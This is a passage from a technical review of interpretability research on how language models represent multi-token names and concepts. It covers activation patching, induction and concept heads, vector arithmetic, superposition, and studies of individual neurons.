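Lack of space in the activation doesn't explain this, because Morand and colleagues could train artificial vectors that made the model write out almost any name of reasonable length. A model presumably doesn't need to pack a whole name into its last token when it can read the earlier tokens directly.

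These results make it unlikely that every name becomes a complete unit at its last token. Frequent names can mostly be read from that position alone. For many rare names, it holds only a partial description, and the rest remains spread across the name's other tokens. Even when the model fails to write "Guenther Huber" from one activation, that activation may still distinguish him from other people in the same article. It could hold enough information for the model to follow the text without containing his full name.

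It's also unclear at what point the model has finished building a name's representation. When Morand and colleagues removed the output of a single attention or MLP block, only removals in the first layer had much effect on the final activation. They conclude that the model builds the representation gradually, with a lot of redundancy.

Task vectors also work at positions outside a name, a use Morand and colleagues call the Entity Lens. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the lens produced "Paris" at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark". Neither name appears in the sentence, so the activations must have led the model beyond the wording. But the task vector is trained to make the model write a name whatever the activation contains. The lens also produced "Edmonton" from this sentence, so a single output needs support from other evidence.

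### The same concept in different languages

Changing the language is a demanding test of whether a representation stays the same across different wordings. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched activations from one translation prompt into another in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt contained five example translations, followed by a word to translate. In one case, the source prompt asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese.

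The researchers copied the activation at the end of the source prompt to the end of the target prompt, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In tests on 200 pairs of prompts, patching in layers 12–16 changed the output language but not the concept. By that depth, the end of the prompt already encodes the output language, but the concept doesn't reach it from the earlier word until a few layers later.

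To change the concept without changing the language, Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its activations at a chosen layer and every layer above. When the replacement began at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", taking the concept from the German word and the output language from the target prompt.

This result has two possible explanations. The model could represent the concept of a book in the same way whatever the language, or it could have a German version and know how to translate that version into Chinese. To distinguish them, the researchers averaged the activations for one concept across five source prompts with different input and output languages. If each activation is the sum of a shared concept vector and a vector for its language, the average is:

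mean activation = concept vector + mean of the language vectors

The averaged activation still represented the concept, and the probability of the right Chinese word rose. If the model had a separate version of the concept for each language, the average would be a mixture that it had never learned to translate, and accuracy should fall. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't produce this rise, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages and not just from reducing noise. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

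The result is strong evidence for a large shared component, but it doesn't show that the representations are identical. Five slightly different vectors for "book" could still have a usable average. Dumas and colleagues say concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways.

The translation test measures only the first token of the answer, so the researchers also inserted the averaged activations into a prompt for a definition, which required a whole phrase. The definitions were as good as or better than those the model wrote when it received the word normally, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The concept can therefore guide an answer of many tokens. But all the concepts were simple, mostly things one could draw, and the patch replaced activations at many layers. The experiment doesn't establish that a single activation of a name like "Philippus van Limborch"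 would work equally well across languages.

### One position can hold more than a name

A single position can carry information about much longer stretches of text. Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, asked Gemma 2 9B to write about two topics in turn. They saved the activations at the paragraph break between the topics and copied them into a prompt that contained only a paragraph break. The model then wrote a paragraph close in meaning to the original second one, at an average distance of 0.214. The distance was 0.973 without the transfer and 0.303 when the model received the original paragraph's first two words instead.

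The transfer included all 42 layers, so the activations it moved already favoured a particular next word. In examples with more complex topics, it often carried only part of the subject, such as "alternative energy" without "storage". In *ParaScopes*, a later study of Llama 3.2 3B, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) estimated that the activations at a paragraph break were about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. The last position of a name can therefore probably hold more than the name, so a Patchscope may pick up information about what comes next as well as about the person.

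### When familiar associations override the activation

All of these methods rely on the model to put its own activation into words, and the model's usual associations can distort the result. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They take the activation for "broccoli" from the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and insert it into a question about whether x is green or purple. The model tends to answer "green", because broccoli is usually green.

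The researchers built a test set from objects and colours that often occur together in a large collection of web text. Without other information, the model clearly preferred one colour for each object in one part of the set and had no such preference in the other. The source prompt always gave the less common colour, and the researchers counted how often the model named it. Across four models, the success rate was on average 18.8% lower for objects with a clearly preferred colour, with drops ranging from 11.8% to 28.5%.

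Their correction, BALOR, compares the patched question with an ordinary one that contains the word itself, such as "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The ordinary question shows what the model would answer from association alone. BALOR then adjusts the score of every possible next token:

corrected logit = (1 + α) × patched logit − α × ordinary logit

The number α sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, the patched question gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" 4, while the ordinary question gives them 6 and 2. With α = 1, the corrected logit is 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for "green" and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple". The correction has no effect if inserting the activation leaves the logits unchanged.

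The table shows how often the models named the unusual colour for objects with a strong association. In the open version, they completed a sentence instead of choosing between two colours:

| Model | Two colours | Two colours, corrected | Open | Open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
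| Qwen3-4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

Without the correction, every model did worse than a coin toss when choosing between two colours. The correction also helped with most questions about gender, nationality, religion and age. But the unusual answer is always the right one in this test, so a method that pushed the model away from its usual answer would also score well. To show that BALOR recovers what the activation contains, researchers would also need source prompts where the broccoli is green.

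A Patchscope is better at identifying a famous person than at showing what a particular text has added about them. The model might even fill in a name that the activation doesn't yet contain. An activation that contained only "Princess of Wales" could lead it to describe Diana, since she is the best-known holder of the title. The readings at layers 4 and 5 count against this, because the model described the title there without naming her. Repeating the experiment with a less famous princess of Wales would be a better check.

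### Where the facts in a description come from

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection by testing whether descriptions of activations reveal anything that the model couldn't say after reading the original text. On six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. Patchscopes averaged 38%, and a method that trains the describing model to answer questions about activations reached 64%. A correct answer on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the fact was in the activation.

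Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained one copy of Llama on their biographies. They inserted that copy's activations into another copy that had not been trained on the biographies. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the first copy had learned the facts.

In the reverse test, only the describing model had learned about the invented people. Patchscopes got 24–50% of the answers right, depending on the attribute, when it should have scored zero if the describing model had reported only what the other model's activations contained. The activations apparently carried enough of each name for the describing model to recognise the person and supply the facts itself.

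This is a serious problem for claims about what an activation contains, and it also affects newer methods that turn activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders and Concept Lens. It is less of a problem for the claim that an activation identifies a name, since the describing model has to recognise the person before it can add facts about them. In the Diana example, the same model produces and describes the activation, so her dates do come from that model's knowledge, but the experiment can't show whether the layers below the patch had already retrieved them.

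## Removing the attention heads that copy words and names

A researcher using a Patchscope chooses where an activation goes, but in an ordinary run, attention heads move information between positions. If a model uses the activation at the end of a name to represent the whole name, some heads should read from that position when the model needs the name again. Researchers have looked for these heads in copying tasks, where the model repeats or translates an earlier word, and tested their role by removing them.

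### How induction heads copy text

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Suppose a text mentions a waxwing, a bird whose name the tokenizer splits into w + ax + wing, and the model has just read "w" for the second time. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe how the model copies the next token:

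1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer adds information to the activation at "ax" that the preceding token was "w".
2. At the second "w", the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token was also "w", which leads it to "ax".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "ax", making it more likely to come next.

The same steps then produce "wing". They work equally well for random tokens, so a model can copy "waxwing" without representing the bird. Models typically have several heads that copy this way. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13–15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

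Copying one token at a time can't explain translation, however. "Pommes de terre" and "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, and no single French token corresponds to "pot" or "atoes". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

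The idea comes from the psychology of reading. According to the dual-route model, people can either sound out a word from its letters or recognise it whole. People with deep dyslexia can no longer sound words out but can still understand them. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

### Finding heads that copy a whole name

Feucht and colleagues searched for both kinds of head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. For concept heads, they used activation patching on one head at a time:

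1. The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens, a multi-token name, a line break and the same random tokens again. The natural continuation is the name.
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so there is no earlier copy of the name.
3. The researchers copy the head's output at the last random token from the clean run into the corrupted run.
4. They supply the name's first token and measure the probability of its second:

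concept copying score = average of [P(second token, head patched) − P(second token, corrupted prompt)]

A head that copies only the next token would contribute "w" at the patched position, which the prompt already supplies. To make "ax" more likely one position later, the head's output must contain information about more of the name than "w". The researchers averaged the score over 1,024 names of people, places and other things. To find token heads, they replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

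Single heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, about ten times the effect of the next strongest. As a control, the researchers measured the effects on the second token of random sequences. In every model, the largest effects were at most a third as large as for names, which suggests that concept heads don't simply copy short lists of tokens. But the tokens of a name are related, so even a vague hint such as "bird" could make "ax" more likely after "w", while no such hint could help with a random sequence.

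A second test looked at where the heads attend. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane" (window + p + ane), its strongest token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, and its strongest concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word. To measure this, Feucht and colleagues calculated two scores from the position just before the copy begins:

- The next-token matching score is the average attention to the first token of a random sequence.
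- The last-token matching score is the average attention to the final token of a name with two to five tokens.

They weighted attention by the size of the vector it brings in, because heads often attend to uninformative positions such as the start of the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with next-token matching, and the concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with last-token matching. Both correlations were significant in all four models. Heads that help produce the later tokens of a name therefore usually attend to the end of the name, where the patching and probing studies found most of the information about it.

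Concept heads are concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and occur more often in late layers. In OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the four strongest concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17. This depth makes sense if earlier layers have to assemble a name before a head can copy it.

### What the model loses without each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues used vocabulary lists to test what each kind of head contributes. A typical prompt lists ten French words, then their English translations with the tenth missing. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, including copies of nonsense made from random tokens. They removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind by replacing the heads' outputs at every position with their average outputs on ordinary text, then checked the first token of the model's answer on 1,024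 prompts per task.

In Llama-2-7B, the two removals had nearly opposite effects:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense | Little effect | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |

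The gap in performance between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads removed, out of 1,024 heads in the model. If removal had damaged the model in general, performance on both groups of tasks should have dropped. The model could still copy English words after either kind of head was removed, presumably because it can copy a familiar word by its meaning or by its tokens. Removing both kinds of head at once would test this explanation.

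The separation was clearer for words with two or three tokens than for words with one. It also varied between models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B harmed nonsense copying too, and removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the model's two kinds of copying may not have fully separated, since it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

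When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama-3-8B similarly condensed a four-line Python loop, which collects every second item in a list, into one line with the same result. The other models did less well on the code, and Pythia's version of the sentence lost much of the meaning. These are individual examples, but the paraphrases resemble the errors in deep dyslexia, which largely preserve the meaning but lose the exact wording.

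A study of pronouns by another group provides exact figures for a related task. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used short texts in which a technician is "he" and a customer, mentioned later, is "she". The model then has to choose the pronoun in a new sentence about the technician. They identified heads that favoured the technician's pronoun regardless of which person came last, and set those heads' outputs to zero:

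| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | −7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | −7 points |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | −2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | −4 points |

A few heads therefore matter a lot in some models and hardly at all in others. Heads that copy the most recent pronoun were generally harder to isolate because no small group stood out. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing just one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the two kinds of copying can compete.

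Trinley and colleagues interpret the first group as concept heads that retrieve the technician and his pronoun together. But they identified these heads from only 50 examples, with a different test from Feucht and colleagues', and used another 50 to measure the effect of removing them. The pronouns were also single tokens. The results support a distinction between copying by association and copying by position, but provide little evidence about names that span several tokens.

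### The same meaning in another language

Removing attention heads can lower translation accuracy even if those heads don't carry the word's meaning, because translation also depends on information about which task to perform. Function vector heads supply this information by outputting a representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Feucht and colleagues found that removing function vector heads also makes the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms.

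To distinguish the two roles, the researchers repeated the translation patching of Dumas and colleagues but transferred only the outputs of selected heads. In one case, the source prompt was for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the end of the source prompt to the end of the target prompt, Llama-2-7B wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the copied outputs had changed the concept but not the output language.

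Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, reports that the effect was strongest with 80 heads, when the patched concept appeared almost 40% of the time. This is close to the model's normal accuracy when translating from Japanese to Chinese, so the transfer worked about as well as the model's translation ability allowed. Because the transfer took dozens of heads, no single head seems to carry all of a word's meaning, even if the model assembles that meaning at one position.

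Patching function vector heads sometimes had the opposite effect. With a French–English source prompt and a German–Russian target prompt, the model kept the target's concept but wrote it in English. The same patch from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian, so patching does not separate concept from language equally well for every pair of prompts.

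### Arithmetic with words

The weights of concept heads can also be used to examine an activation outside a copying task. Each head has a matrix V that extracts information from the position it attends to and a matrix O that writes the result into the residual stream. Multiplying an activation by OV gives the vector the head would write if it put all its attention on that position. Feucht and colleagues added these products for the strongest concept heads to make a concept lens:

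concept lens = Σ OV

They applied it in Llama-2-7B to the activation at "inals" in "cardinals" and converted the result into tokens. The tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds depending on the prompt, so the information these heads copy reflects what the word means in its context.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the lens to test whether differences between words follow a regular pattern. In static word vectors, researchers had found relationships such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Feucht, Wallace and Bau looked for the same pattern in Llama-2-7B:

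1. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and saved the activation at the word's last token.
2. They multiplied the activations by the concept lens, built from 80 heads.
3. They calculated Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector among all the words in the task was Beijing.

This gave the right capital 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw activations, and was about as accurate as prompting the model with five examples and a question. A token lens, built in the same way from token heads, worked better for changes in spelling. It was about 80% accurate on analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing, compared with about 30% for raw activations.

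The last-token activation therefore seems to hold both a word's meaning and its written form, and each kind of head extracts more of one than the other. This helps explain how a model can copy a word exactly despite token erasure.

For some relationships, such as "big" and "bigger", the lens did no better than adding the OV matrices of all the heads. The arithmetic can't represent opposites, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step from "impossible" back to "possible". The arithmetic also failed for US national parks and their states. Long names like these would be a better test of how the model represents multi-token concepts than famous capitals are.

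The word "subspace" in the paper's title is also used loosely. A true concept subspace would contain only some of the directions in an activation, but the sum of 80 heads uses all 4,096. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions preserved accuracy but didn't improve it. This shows that a small part of the activation is enough for these analogies, but not that the model stores meaning separately.

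### Backup heads and heads with several roles

The removal and patching results are good evidence that whole-word and token-by-token copying coexist. Şahin and colleagues found further support by training a 1-billion-parameter model with an objective that excluded tokens an induction head could predict. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model, but concept heads still developed. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce rather than copy, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of OLMo-2-7B's concept heads had behaved like token heads earlier in training, but this experiment suggests that concept heads can develop without strong token copying first.

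Removing heads gives stronger evidence that they matter than that they don't, because other heads may take over. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing each model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit it got from repeated text. The lowest figure was for GPT-2-large, where other heads evidently compensated. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every identified induction head reduced two smaller models to chance on a sequence-prediction task, but a model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance. So if a model can still do a task without its concept heads, it may normally use them for that task and fall back on other heads when they are removed.

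The labels are also approximate. Researchers usually identify induction heads on random repeated text, where a head can only help by copying, but the same head may have another role in ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points to heads that pass the usual test for induction but also match words across translations of a sentence. In Llama-2-7B, the third-strongest token head also often attends to the ends of names. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a whole concept. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function vector head, so removing it may take away information about the task as well as the word's meaning.

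The evidence is also less direct for names than for ordinary words. Feucht and colleagues used names to find the concept heads, but their removal tests used vocabulary words and their patching tests used simple concepts such as "child". Asking a model to write "Neil Young" in another script, with and without its concept heads, would show whether it depends on them for names too.

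## Neurons that respond to particular names and phrases

Attention heads can gather the tokens of a name at one position, but the patching experiments on split words suggest that MLPs do much of the combining. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each has its own input weights and adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's strength:

strength = f(input weights · activation)

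contribution = strength × output vector

Here f is the MLP's nonlinear function, and a neuron fires when its strength is far from zero. If a model had one neuron for each name, researchers could find its representation of "Michael Jordan" by looking for a neuron that fires only when "Jordan" follows "Michael".

### Early finds

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the nonlinear function in their models' MLPs to make the neurons easier to interpret. In randomised, blinded checks, more of the neurons then seemed to match a recognisable concept, phrase or category. Some neurons in the early layers responded to words that the tokenizer had split, such as "Libertarian" (Libert + arian). The researchers called this detokenization, and later studies of split words adopted the term.

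Not every phrase appears to have its own neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) with sparse probes, which are limited to a small, fixed number of neurons. If a probe that uses one neuron detects a phrase as well as a probe that uses many, that neuron may be dedicated to the phrase. For phrases such as "social security", the early layers of ordinary models relied on combinations of polysemantic neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases.

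### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in small artificial networks. A model uses superposition if it represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, by giving each concept a pattern that overlaps with others. In this invented example, four neurons represent six phrases:

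| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| prime factor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| black hole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red tape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| jet lag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron fires on three unrelated phrases, so none is interpretable alone. But a later layer can detect "social security" by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 from the sum, and setting any negative result to zero. The result is 1 for "social security" and 0 for the other five phrases.

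The scheme fails when two phrases are present together. The activations for "prime factor" and "black hole" add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), which activates the detectors for all six phrases. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Names fit this condition well, because usually only one name ends at a given token. With 10,000 neurons there are nearly 50 million pairs, although interference would limit how many a real model could use.

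Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition. If two neurons represent one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are no more concepts than neurons, so the model doesn't need superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of several alternative explanations for polysemanticity, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

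### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind tried to explain neuron by neuron how a model gets from a name to a fact. Their series of posts, *Fact Finding*, examines Pythia 2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about golf. They chose 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Many people share the first name "Michael" or the surname "Jordan", so the model usually has to combine the two to find the sport.

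The researchers removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its answers:

1. They replaced everything from layer 16 upwards with a linear probe that reads the sport from the last token of the name. They built the probe from the weights of one attention head and the unembedding, without training it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.
2. They applied the same probe to earlier layers and found that it was already about 90% accurate at layer 6.
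3. They gave the model the name without the rest of the prompt, which lowered accuracy only slightly.
4. They removed the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards. Combined with the earlier simplifications, this left accuracy at 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers.
5. For two-token names, they replaced the output of the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

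The remaining five MLPs, in layers 2–6, received the sum of the two name vectors and produced the sport with 86% accuracy. Busigin and Pinter later found the same two stages in split words, whereas these are real names with no single-token form. But the task has only three possible answers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the MLPs have identified the individual player.

The MLPs have to do more than read the sum. Any linear score f for basketball would satisfy

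f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the score is high for the two real players, it must also be high for at least one of the invented ones. To avoid this, the model needs something like a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either name alone.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The simpler hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that each neuron computes the AND for several athletes directly from their name tokens, then adds all the facts the model has stored about them. A neuron could compute the AND like the detector in the superposition example, where (Michael + Jordan − 1) is positive only when both names are present. Google DeepMind researchers tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

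If each neuron works directly from the tokens, the five MLPs shouldn't depend on one another. The researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLPs, and performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from the first MLP. This test is the weakest of the three, because the first MLP might only rescale the name vectors in a way that the later ones rely on.

The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, removed each neuron in turn at the "Jordan" position, and measured how much each fact depended on it. The correlations between the neurons' effects on different facts were very low. Only the effects on the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games he played in were moderately correlated, possibly because both facts are years.

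For the third prediction, they measured how far a neuron behaves like an AND:

excess = S(Michael Jordan) − S(other first name + Jordan) − S(Michael + other surname) + S(other first name + other surname)

Here S is the neuron's average strength for names of each kind. The excess is 0 if the neuron adds evidence from the two tokens separately, positive if it acts like an AND, and negative if it acts like an OR. In neurons that directly affect the predicted sport, the nonlinear function typically accounted for about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neurons' input, so earlier MLPs had done most of the combining.

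Their second hypothesis, hash and lookup, allowed for this intermediate step. The first few MLPs would turn each pair of tokens into an arbitrary code, nearly unrelated to the code for any other pair, and later MLPs would connect the codes to facts. The shared first name would then no longer give "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" similar representations.

The evidence for the hash and lookup hypothesis was mixed. The outputs of most MLPs were 60–70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the two tokens, as the hypothesis predicts. But a purely arbitrary code should contain no information about an athlete's sport, and probes became steadily better at reading the sport through these layers, with a larger improvement between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for invented combinations of the same names, so the early layers already treat familiar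 names differently. The researchers rejected the pure version of the hypothesis. A partial version could still be true, but they found it very hard to test.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. Its activation distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.893, and its output raised the score for baseball and lowered the score for football. Replacing its activation with its average value increased the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal already present in its input, but when the researchers removed that signal, the AUROC was still 0.83.

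The neuron represents a property that hundreds of names share, not any one name. It also fired on unrelated text in Wikipedia, such as "External" in "External links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader's comment on the post suggests that the neuron helps in the second case because its output is evidence against American football, which has no goalkeepers. An input that looks unrelated can therefore make sense given the neuron's output.

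The researchers wrote that their wider attempt to explain the five MLPs mostly failed. They suspected that there may be little to find, because no general rule links athletes' names to their sports. The fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball. The five MLPs also contain about 50,000 neurons, far more than the 1,500 facts in the study, so many different explanations could fit the same data. The researchers recommended treating these layers as a lookup table for names and studying the representations it produces.

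### Judging a neuron by its output

By 2026, several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the learned dictionaries that many researchers had replaced them with.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They used the J-lens, which scores vocabulary tokens, to translate each neuron's output vector into words. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

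Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has one role. A lot of earlier research relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, and such a description of this neuron doesn't mention John.

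Neurons in models like this one can have positive or negative strength, because the strength is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the strength is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. The John neuron's gate is open only when its strength is negative, so "John" comes from the reversed vector. A researcher who translated only the original vector could miss the connection to "John".

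Shone and Dunlap agree with earlier work that facts are spread across many neurons. Researchers usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still see how the model recalls it.

The 1% figure depends on what counts as a concept. By this measure, a neuron that adds "John" for two reasons has one meaning, but a researcher interested in who the text refers to would count two. The J-lens also works with single vocabulary tokens, so if a neuron's vector stood for the password tool specifically, the lens might still show only "John", perhaps alongside related words.

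### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including an image-model circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

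In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change since then to better tools and newer models.

The essay offers another explanation for neurons with several triggers, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron acquires new triggers related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter sequence. The neuron therefore responds to both an abbreviation and the phrase it stands for. Its remaining response to "iy" would look unrelated to anyone who hadn't followed its training.

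Even neurons for famous names can respond to related subjects. Cammarata describes neurons for Titanic and Trump that also fire weakly, the first on other voyages and steam engines, and the second on people associated with Trump. Whether a neuron responds to only one thing therefore depends on how weak a response the researcher counts. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% figure as a rough guide.

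Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many smaller MLPs, called experts. They tested three properties:

- **Sparsity.** They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of the effect comes from the few neurons that fire strongly.
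- **Number of roles.** They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.
- **Predictability.** AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would make the neuron fire. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong firings with firings predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

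The last result is the strongest because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% figure comes from an easier test, which compares passages that make the neuron fire with random text. A description as vague as "American place names" might do well on this test for the Colorado neuron. Testing with passages about Utah and Wyoming would show whether the description is specific enough.

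In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions how far the results extend, asking what texts Goodfire used and suggesting harder ones, such as prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Rare names would be a similar challenge, since Morand and colleagues often failed to recover them from one activation.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left untouched an expert that processes every token. If that expert is included, Goodfire's method keeps about 18%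 of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

These numbers weaken the claim that a model's computation is easy to follow. Even if each neuron is readable, a complete explanation of one prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

### Whether the two views conflict

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. The main studies here asked different questions:

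| Study | Question about a neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Does it combine the tokens of a name by itself? | Usually not, because several MLPs share the work |
| Shone and Dunlap | Does it add two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases |
| Tigges and colleagues | Can a short description predict its firing and its effect? | Largely, when it fires strongly |

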